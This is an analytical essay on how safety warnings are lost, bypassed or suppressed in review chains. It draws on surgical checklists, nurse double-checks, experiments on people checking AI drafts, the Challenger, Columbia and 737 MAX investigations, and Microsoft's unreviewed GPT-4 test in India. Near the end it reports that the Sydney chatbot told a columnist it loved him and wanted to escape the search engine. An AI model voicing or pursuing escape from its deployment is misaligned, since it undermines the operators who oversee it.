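*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) describes a trial of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The trial covered more than 7,600 patients, according to MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*, and the rate of complications fell from 11% to 7%. The researchers compared patients before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist, but had no control group of hospitals that didn't use it.

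In 2014 Urbach and colleagues compared results before and after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* gives this as a relative reduction of 8.5%, compared with 47% in the 2009 study.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals were already good. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, a study of a Chilean hospital where the odds of dying fell by almost 30%, suggests that checklists help most where care has room to improve. This is plausible, although four of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study were in Toronto, Seattle, London and Auckland.

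Another explanation for the uneven results of large programmes is that a hospital can adopt a checklist without its surgeons changing what they do. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues argue this in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. They built a twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina that was meant to change how surgical teams behave, rather than relying on handing out the form.

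The 2009 result may also have been partly due to other improvements made at the same time. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of millions of hospital admissions in which surgical deaths fell by 37% in relative terms after Scotland introduced the checklist. Patients who had no surgery did not show this improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, and nobody can separate their effects. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* found mixed results across 25 studies.

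The worry about empty compliance is the one that applies most directly to an AI company. A release form could have a box to confirm that the safety group has compared the summary with the tester's logs, and a manager in a hurry could tick it without asking anyone. A hospital performs thousands of operations a year, so it can discover later that its checklist isn't working. An AI company that releases a handful of major models, and hopes never to see a catastrophe, has no comparable way to find out.

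### Does a second checker help?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older, classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

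*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checking reduces errors. Only one of the three good studies found a significant benefit, and only three of the 13 reported whether the second nurse had worked independently.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues report that observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of those checks (1%) were independent. Almost all the others were what researchers call primed checks, in which one nurse first tells the other something that could influence the answer.

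These required checks had no detectable effect on errors, though a moderate benefit can't be ruled out. Each check took more than six minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. The voluntary checks may have been more careful. But the checks weren't assigned at random, so careful nurses may have volunteered more often, or nurses may have had more time on those shifts.

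A safety group that reads a team's slides and agrees with them has done a primed check. The company's records would show nearly perfect compliance, as the hospital's would have. In an independent check, a second tester would receive the model and the question without the first tester's answer. This takes more work, and *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, from the ISMP, an American institute for medication safety, sensibly recommends that hospitals keep such checks but use them judiciously. An AI company could similarly reserve them for the few findings that would stop a release.

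### Approving what an AI has written

If an AI system drafts the summary of the safety tests, the person who signs it also starts from an answer she did not work out herself. Several recent experiments have put people in this position, though none used AI safety reports.

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately deal with the errors. The sample is small, but the doctors were trained and were checking material in their own field.

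Reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but had planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. The lead's 3% would be hard to catch for the same reason, since the number itself is correct.

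Half the participants also had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A company that lets staff object only if they can propose a fix would probably hear fewer objections, including fewer valid ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but it was only 75 pence, so this result is weak evidence of how share options affect a reviewer's judgement.

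*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether the problem is specific to AI or applies to drafts in general, in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with every answer marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was either 8 or 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and others that an AI had.

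When the proposal was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. The study's regression estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The AI label therefore added some error, but most of the error was also present when teachers thought the proposal came from a colleague, even though they could have worked out the grade by counting. No group graded without a proposal, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from seeing one.

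The criminologist Ian Adams and his colleagues asked 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of 22 years, to assess 80 police reports without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-drafted police reports, 20 of them did. Supervisors rated these as less accurate but approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22%. The accuracy result is fairly weak statistically, and overall quality ratings did not differ. But if it holds up, reviewers can notice that a document is worse and still be just as likely to approve it, so approval counts would not show what they had noticed.

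AI can also improve human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant that cited relevant passages when they checked whether court filings met legal requirements. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they worked faster. The citations probably helped, because reviewers could go straight to the evidence and judge it for themselves.

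### AI as the second checker

Companies could also have an AI system check a report that a person wrote. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30. Together the reviewers found 93, as theory would predict if their mistakes only partly overlap. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, and a reviewer could find every error by flagging every sentence.

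All seven errors that no system found were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in AI systems that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. Given a flawed note and a correct one, the systems scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time if it contained something false. If something was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

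This is a serious limitation for a sign-off chain, because concerns are often lost by omission. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A company could do the same with a tester's report and the slide that summarises it. For example, the list might include "Ten of the 12 failures came from the 40 longest sessions", which the slide leaves out. Even so, their most sensitive method caught only 37% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the good ones.

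The AI checker also needs access to the original evidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements but could look up only a limited number of lines. It caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine.

### Where the results agree and clash

Studies of second checks show fairly consistently that reviewers need to examine the evidence themselves. Nurses who heard the answer first added little, and the AI reviewer was useless until it was given the source. The evidence on how far to trust AI is less consistent. Greek teachers gave harsh AI grades too much weight, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of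 what the radiologists already knew. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Telling every reviewer to distrust AI drafts would therefore help some reviewers and make others worse.

The hospital's double-checks showed a clear benefit when they were voluntary but not when they were required. Even so, making checks voluntary would be risky for an AI company, because people in a hurry to launch are the least likely to volunteer for another review. It would be better to keep checks compulsory and have the second reviewer record a judgement from the logs before she sees anyone else's summary.

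## Accident investigations: Challenger, Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident investigators have traced warnings through whole review chains, among colleagues whose jobs depended on the outcome, whereas experimenters usually study one messenger or one checker at a time. The investigators' fullest record is of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart a little over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, questioned people at every level and published their memos, charts and faxes.

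Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep burning gas inside. On Challenger, one of these joints leaked, and the flame reached the main fuel tank. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because cold would stiffen the rubber.

### Four levels of readiness review

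NASA certified each flight through four levels of review, which it numbered from the top down.

| Level | People responsible | Content of the certification |
|---|---|---|
| IV | The contractors, including Thiokol | In writing, that the parts they supplied were ready to fly |
| III | NASA's project managers at the Johnson and Marshall centres, and the director of Kennedy, the launch site | That each part of the shuttle, and the launch equipment, was ready |
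| II | Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at Johnson | That each project had finished manufacture, assembly and tests and held its contractors' certificates |
| I | Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight | That the whole shuttle was ready, about two weeks before launch |

The boosters went through even more levels of review. A chart that NASA showed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident in February 1986 lists seven successive boards for them, each with its own chair. According to the chart, nobody raised O-ring damage at any of these boards.

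Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed the company's certificate on 9 January. Six days later he and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, signed the endorsement that went to higher management. The review papers for the flight were several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem.

Two days before launch, a Mission Management Team took over responsibility for the shuttle's readiness, and its leaders asked everyone to report new concerns, so the question could still be reopened. On paper, this sign-off chain was stronger than any an AI company has published, with a named person at each level and a definite statement to sign.

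### How damage to the seals became acceptable

NASA had known about the weakness in the booster joint for more than eight years. In a 1977 test, pressure inside the booster made the joint open slightly, when the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol did not think this would matter much, but engineers at Marshall called its position "completely unacceptable" in a memo of January 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the memo and no sign that Thiokol received it.

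On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) of an O-ring that it was never supposed to reach. Nobody reported the damage at the next Level I review. A year later, NASA accepted that the second O-ring might not seal if the first one failed, and changed the joint's rating to "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so a Level I official signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers continued to treat the second ring as a backup. One tracking system at Marshall still showed the old rating five weeks after the Challenger accident.

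O-ring damage became common in 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA approved the next flight on that margin of about 5%. A safety check caused part of the damage. Technicians had begun to test the joints with higher-pressure air to make sure that the rings sealed, but the air blew holes in the protective putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. NASA and Thiokol knew this and kept the higher pressure because the weaker test could miss a bad seal.

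The coldest launch before the Challenger accident was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Soot got past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol analysed the damage at length, and the 18-page briefing that Mulloy took to a review at Marshall included a warning that cold made such leaks more likely. By the Level I review, the briefing had been cut to one chart, which listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature. This is a clear example of loss, and it closely resembles the invented case of the tester whose three pages became one line.

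The damage was worse on a flight that April. In the joint where the nozzle meets the booster, the first ring never sealed, and gas eroded 0.171 inches of it. The latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070 inches. Mulloy responded by placing a "launch constraint" on later flights. Marshall defined this as a problem that blocked a launch until engineers resolved it or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy discussed the problem at each review and then waived the constraint himself, six times in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know that the constraint existed.

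The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, but the leak that destroyed Challenger was in a joint between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on those joints too. He answered that in earlier cases the first ring had eroded but still sealed, and that damage to a second ring was new. Ride suggested that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have made him doubt the similar one for the joints between segments. Mulloy blamed a pressure test on the nozzle joint too weak to reveal a bad seal, and said the other joints were already getting the stronger test.

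The record of the launch constraint also became inaccurate. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close its open O-ring problems, although the repair was far from finished. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he wrote it "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's tracking system listed the matter as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it was why the constraint had not come up at Challenger's readiness review. His explanation fits the dates poorly, because the top-level review took place on 15 January, eight days before the matter was listed as closed, though the system had noted Thiokol's request in December.

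### The teleconference of 27 January

The discussion began around 1 p.m. on the day before the launch, when Lawrence Wear, a NASA manager at Marshall, asked a Thiokol colleague whether the forecast cold worried the company. The cold did worry Thiokol, whose engineers in Utah heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, asked them to recommend a minimum temperature and insisted that engineers, not programme managers, should make the decision.

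On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be arguing for a delay. He suggested bringing in Marshall's director and preparing to tell Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed an answer. Reinartz later confirmed to the commission that he was the one who decided not to take the matter to Level II.

Thirty-four people took part in the second call, which began at 8:45 p.m. No one from NASA's safety or quality assurance staff was on it, because nobody had thought to invite them. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that cold rubber would move into the gap more slowly. He likened it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do so. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C).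 Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the company's recommendation to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Mulloy turned to Kilminster, who normally signed for the company, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch.

Up to this point the sign-off chain had worked, because the engineers' concern had reached the person who signed, and he had refused. His refusal was close to a veto, because George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, though he also said the advice appalled him. Mulloy argued that Thiokol's data did not change the existing case for flying, and that the company was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He asked whether it expected NASA to wait until April. Mulloy believed that only people at the launch site heard that remark,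 but a retrospective by The Public's Radio 40 years after the accident reports that Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol engineer who was in Utah, quoted it three weeks after the launch.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with sketches and photographs, and each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers.

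The managers did have technical reasons. Mason recalled tests in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, far more than gas had eroded from the rings in the joints between segments. But Lund explained his decision by a change in the burden of proof. Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready. That evening Lund felt he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't. Boisjoly independently described the same reversal.

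At 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed a single page and faxed it at 11:45.

That page states that the O-rings would be 20°F colder than on any earlier flight, that they would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past the first ring. It then calls the temperature data inconclusive and relies on the second ring to seal, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that ring in 1982. It does not mention that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. Anyone who read it the next morning would have thought the company had considered a technical concern and resolved it.

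### Who never heard the objection

Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich shortly before midnight. They told him that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy's reasons were that Level III was responsible for the question and had resolved it, and that no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and withdrawn it, and showed him the fax. Lucas was not in the launch chain and did not pass the information on.

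Rogers later asked Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy Space Center director Richard Smith whether they had known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. All four said no. Thomas added that he would not have launched if he had been shown a 53°F limit.

It is hard to say whether Mulloy and Reinartz suppressed the concern or merely lost it. They knew about it and chose not to pass it up, which looks like suppression. But they had discussed it openly with more than 30 people, and the contractor's signed recommendation gave them a reason to think it was settled. A rule that any initial "no" from a contractor must go to the top, even if the contractor later changes its mind, would have removed the need to judge their motives.

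Another warning did reach Aldrich, but it did not stop the launch. Ice covered the launch tower that morning, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, feared that pieces would hit it. Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's space transportation division, told his managers to make sure NASA understood that the company thought it unsafe to fly. By his own account, Petrone's representative told the 9 a.m. meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk. The commission also found the statement difficult to read as a recommendation against launching, though it thought NASA should have taken the concern more seriously. The ice did not cause the accident, but the exchange shows why reviewers at a level that can say "no" need to use that word.

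Before Challenger's launch, an ice crew with an infrared thermometer measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the lower part of the right booster. The crew did not report the reading because the launch rules set no limit for surface temperature. According to *Warning Signals Were Lost*, the Los Angeles Times' 1986 report on the hearings, the crew had taken the readings in case anyone ever wanted to study them.

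In the same article, Deke Slayton, one of NASA's first astronauts, makes a good case against sending everything upwards. He said that if the top people had to receive every fine detail, a shuttle would launch about once in ten years. He was right that managers must filter, but Thiokol's recommendation was not a fine detail, because the company had built the boosters and said not to use them.

### Two readings of the decision

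The Rogers Commission found the launch decision flawed because the people who made it lacked the facts. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and concluded that Thiokol reversed its position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. The Public's Radio reports that Thiokol's $800 million contract with NASA was up for renewal that year and included a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch.

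The commission's evidence shows that informing headquarters was not enough to stop the flights. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring damage. The briefing called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" but, in the same list of recommendations, judged it safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Shuttle flights continued after headquarters had heard about the damage, though it had not heard about the danger of cold.

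In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, including those for waivers, rather than knowingly breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Over several years they had come to see a known fault as normal, which she called the normalization of deviance. Each flight that returned with damaged seals seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable, so the next review started from a lower standard. Stan Graves, who was later chief engineer for the shuttle's booster motors, traces the pattern flight by flight in *Creating a World Class Safety Culture* (2020). He shows that each new worst case became the definition of ordinary performance for later flights. The same tendency appears in the experiments on near misses.

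Vaughan's reading also explains the conduct of the engineers, who had helped write the case for flying. In February 1985 Thiokol had judged the soot "not desirable" but "acceptable". McDonald, who argued hard against the launch, had signed the December request to close the O-ring problems. Boisjoly told the commission that some of his test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal temperatures. On the night of the 27th the engineers asked NASA to reject a position their company had supported for years.

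But managers did not follow every rule. NASA required projects to report launch constraints to Level II, and Marshall did not. Aldrich also said that critical problems should have come to him and, through him, to Level I. The two readings are compatible here, because people who no longer see a problem as critical will sincerely believe that the rule about critical problems does not apply.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If senior managers lacked facts, NASA needed better reporting. If the organisation had come to treat the fault as normal, better reporting would have given more people the same reassuring account, and NASA needed someone who had not taken part in the earlier approvals.

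### How clear was the danger?

Everyone who reads the record now knows which warning mattered. At the time, Thiokol's managers looked only at flights with damage to the joints between segments. These had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage, and a pattern appeared:

- at 66°F (19°C) or above, 3 of 20 flights had damage;
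- at 63°F (17°C) or below, all 4 did.

If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would have had about a 1 in 300 chance of including the four coldest flights (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21). This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after the accident.

Graves thinks the engineers' case was much weaker than it now looks. On five of the seven flights, a jet of gas had scorched a ring that was otherwise sealing, and this kind of damage did not depend on temperature in the models of the time. Soot had got past a ring in the joints on only two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. He calls the engineers' concerns about cold "not technically well-founded" and says he would have challenged them in Lund's place. He also notes that five of Challenger's six joints between segments held in the cold. If the sixth had held too,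 the record would have included a success below 28°F (−2°C), and the engineers would have looked wrong.

Graves's account is a useful corrective, but it gives too little weight to Thiokol's bench tests. In 1985 the company measured how well a compressed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the test ended. The seal had to work within a fraction of a second of ignition, so it was less likely to work in the cold. The engineers could not put a probability on failure, but they had good reason to refuse a launch more than 20°F colder than any before it.

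Investigations also start from failures. The 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident went through much the same reviews and returned, and no commission traced the concerns those reviews caught. The Los Angeles Times observed that if NASA had heeded the warnings, the public would have seen only another irritating delay.

### What the engineers said afterwards

Russell told The Public's Radio that he feels most guilty about the moment when the call resumed. He wishes he had said, "There's a dissenting view here." Ebeling believed for 30 years that he should have done more. Boisjoly had no regrets, because he had been talking to the people with the power to stop the launch.

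Boisjoly was right about who was on the line, but Russell's point matters more for designing a review. Nobody at Marshall had heard the argument during the break, and Hardy later told the commission that there were no dissenting responses. If the review had required dissent to be recorded, the page Kilminster signed would have had to list the engineers who disagreed, and none of them would have needed the nerve to interrupt a vice president.

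The missing dissent then affected the investigation. At the first public hearing, Lovingood testified that Thiokol had recommended going ahead, which was true and supported by the fax. Four days later, in a closed session, Mulloy said that everyone had concluded there was no problem with the temperature. McDonald, who was sitting at the back, stood up and told the commissioners that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. Thiokol demoted him, and put him in charge of redesigning the joint only after members of Congress threatened its future contracts. Without him, investigators might have taken much longer to discover the original recommendation.

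### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA changed its launch process so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. On 16 January 2003, a 1.7-pound (0.8 kg) piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. The damage let in hot gas when Columbia returned on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

Foam had come off before, and a few months earlier Graves had attended a readiness review at which a manager explained why the next flight could go ahead despite a recent foam loss. Graves thought the presentation "technically awful". Board members said little. NASA's safety director began to ask questions but stopped after hearing that the formal hazard assessment already listed foam loss as an accepted risk. When the chair polled the room, Graves voted "go" like everyone else. In the corridor afterwards, he told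 a colleague that he would have voted against flying if he had been on the board.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studying the film of the strike wanted better pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, identified three separate requests. All went through informal contacts or engineering managers, and none reached the Mission Management Team as a formal requirement. Linda Ham, the team's chair, learned that somebody was asking the Defense Department for images and tried to find out who needed them, but could not identify an official requester. The request was cancelled on 22 January.

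The engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. They could hardly do this without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. Rodney Rocha, one of the leaders of the analysis, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Two days later, a manager gave the Mission Management Team a short oral summary of the engineers' analysis, which included their tentative conclusion that the shuttle could land safely but very little of their uncertainty.

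According to Graves, Ham, the team's chair, had written on 21 January that the earlier rationale for flying after the foam loss was "lousy then, and still is". Ham privately doubted the reasoning while the formal process continued to treat the risk as accepted. Graves attributes this partly to a culture of silence in formal reviews, where specialists did not question each other's parts of the shuttle.

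### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Columbia board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver, but have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This would address the conflict in Mulloy's role in 1985, when he imposed a constraint, waived it, and was also responsible for getting the boosters to the launch pad. NASA later divided the role among separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine.

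NASA also created a formal route for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it or declare a dissent, which goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the agency's administrator. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. Under such a rule, Boisjoly could have sent his objection past Thiokol's managers if the rule covered contractors and he was willing to use it at 11 p.m. with his employer's contract at stake.

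Graves drew a more modest lesson. He designed a standard format for presenting a technical problem to a readiness board, with seven points to address:

1. whether engineers understand the physics;
2. whether the condition is within past experience;
3. how large the safety margins are;
4. what the worst case would be;
5. whether the damage limits itself;
6. whether the assessment rests on data and tests;
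7. how the problem might interact with other parts.

A board can still approve a flight with gaps in the list, but it has to see them. In one example from the format's inventor, a part had shifted inside the nozzle of two test motors, and the design team recommended going ahead without changes. After managers saw the seven-point assessment, they found the risk unacceptable and had the nozzle redesigned. This is a single case that he chose himself, but it shows managers coming out of a review more cautious than the engineers, unlike in the usual story of Challenger.

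The readiness review for the shuttle Discovery in June 2006 publicly tested the new arrangements. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded "no-go" in writing because they wanted to redesign some foam on the fuel tank first. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their reasons and decided to launch. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue, and that a delay would create worse schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor agreed that the crew could return safely and did not appeal. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later.

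The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right, just as 24 safe landings did not prove that the O-rings were sound. His decision was better than the decision to launch Challenger because of how he made it. He knew who objected and why, the objectors had a chance to take their objections further, and he took responsibility in public. Nobody had to prove that the foam would come off. But the two officials' "no-go" was only advice, and an administrator less willing to listen could have followed the same procedure without learning anything from their objections.

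Russell has been speaking to NASA managers about Challenger since 2025. He told The Public's Radio that they face the same pressure to launch as their predecessors did.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

NASA reviewed its own launches. In aviation, a separate regulator certifies each design but relies heavily on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing appoint some of its own employees to check designs for the FAA, while Boeing still pays them and manages their careers. The FAA does this because it has too few specialists to examine every part of an airliner, and because the people who know a new system best usually work for the company that built it.

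Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not know how much it had changed. They therefore could not review the full change, which in effect bypassed the FAA's review, whether or not anyone intended it to.

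The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation of the 737 MAX in September 2020, including an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, at the height of the certification work. Of the respondents who acted for the FAA as Boeing employees, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Companies seldom run such surveys and almost never publish the results. This one became public because a whistleblower gave it to the committee.

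The survey figures cover only those who answered, and people under pressure may have been either more or less likely to respond. "Undue pressure" could mean anything from an impatient email to a threat, and the survey does not link any of the pressure to MCAS. But delegated checks depend on people who can refuse their employer, and nearly three in ten of those who replied feared what would happen if they complained. In 2020 Congress barred manufacturers' managers from interfering with employees doing this work, with civil penalties for violations.

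Evaluators employed by AI companies are in a similar position, but Boeing's staff had detailed regulations to certify against, including a rule that any failure likely to destroy an aircraft must be extremely improbable. Investigators could later compare the company's assessments with that rule. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wants AI labs to be run like nuclear plants, but nuclear engineers also have limits to measure against. A tester who thinks a model makes too many false reports often has no agreed figure for how many is too many. Her position is closer to Boisjoly's on the teleconference, when a colleague asked him to quantify his concern although the rule book set no minimum temperature for the joint.

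## Disputed AI releases from 2022 to 2025

Evidence about the disputed AI releases of 2022 to 2025 comes from reporters, company statements and, for Microsoft and OpenAI, sworn testimony in a lawsuit. No inquiry like the Rogers Commission's examined these releases. The evidence usually shows roughly what happened, but whether a case counts as loss, bypass or suppression often depends on whose account is right.

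### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company can release the same model to the public. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a joint review process that the two companies set up in 2021. Their Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had to review any model that reached an agreed capability threshold before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft wrote that the companies had applied this process to several models, including GPT-4.

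Before that review, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without telling users which model they were talking to. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. By that account, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the DSB's clearance.

The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was upsetting people before its wide launch. Mollman (2023) reported that users in India had encountered it months earlier, and one complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 that it was rude. After the launch in February 2023, Sydney told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. The complaints from India were evidence from real use, the main thing a limited test can provide. It is unclear whether the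 people who approved the launch had seen them.

Microsoft's account of the tests changed over time. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020 (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*). In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to promise not to disparage OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed it.

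OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. According to The New Yorker, as quoted by Mowshowitz, an employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, said the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

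The Indian test came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who did not think the test had been very dangerous. She objected to the precedent because a company that skips a review when the risk is low may not have the habit of holding one when the risk is high.

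This is the clearest bypass among the disputed releases, because the test went ahead without a required review and Microsoft eventually confirmed the central fact. Altman's silence towards OpenAI's directors is harder to classify, because the concern was lost if he thought the test too minor to mention, but suppressed if he deliberately kept it from them. With routine reports from the DSB, the directors would have learned of the test whether or not Altman mentioned it, but they received none.

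The case also shows a weakness of joint boards. OpenAI could advise against the test, but Microsoft had the model and the search engine and could start it without OpenAI's consent. A joint board can block a release only if each company needs the other's consent to deploy the model.

It is unclear how much the bypass reduced safety. Helen Toner, another director at the time, said in a deposition that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026). The review that Microsoft skipped may therefore have been fairly rough. Even so, reviewers might have asked what the chatbot would do when a user argued with it.

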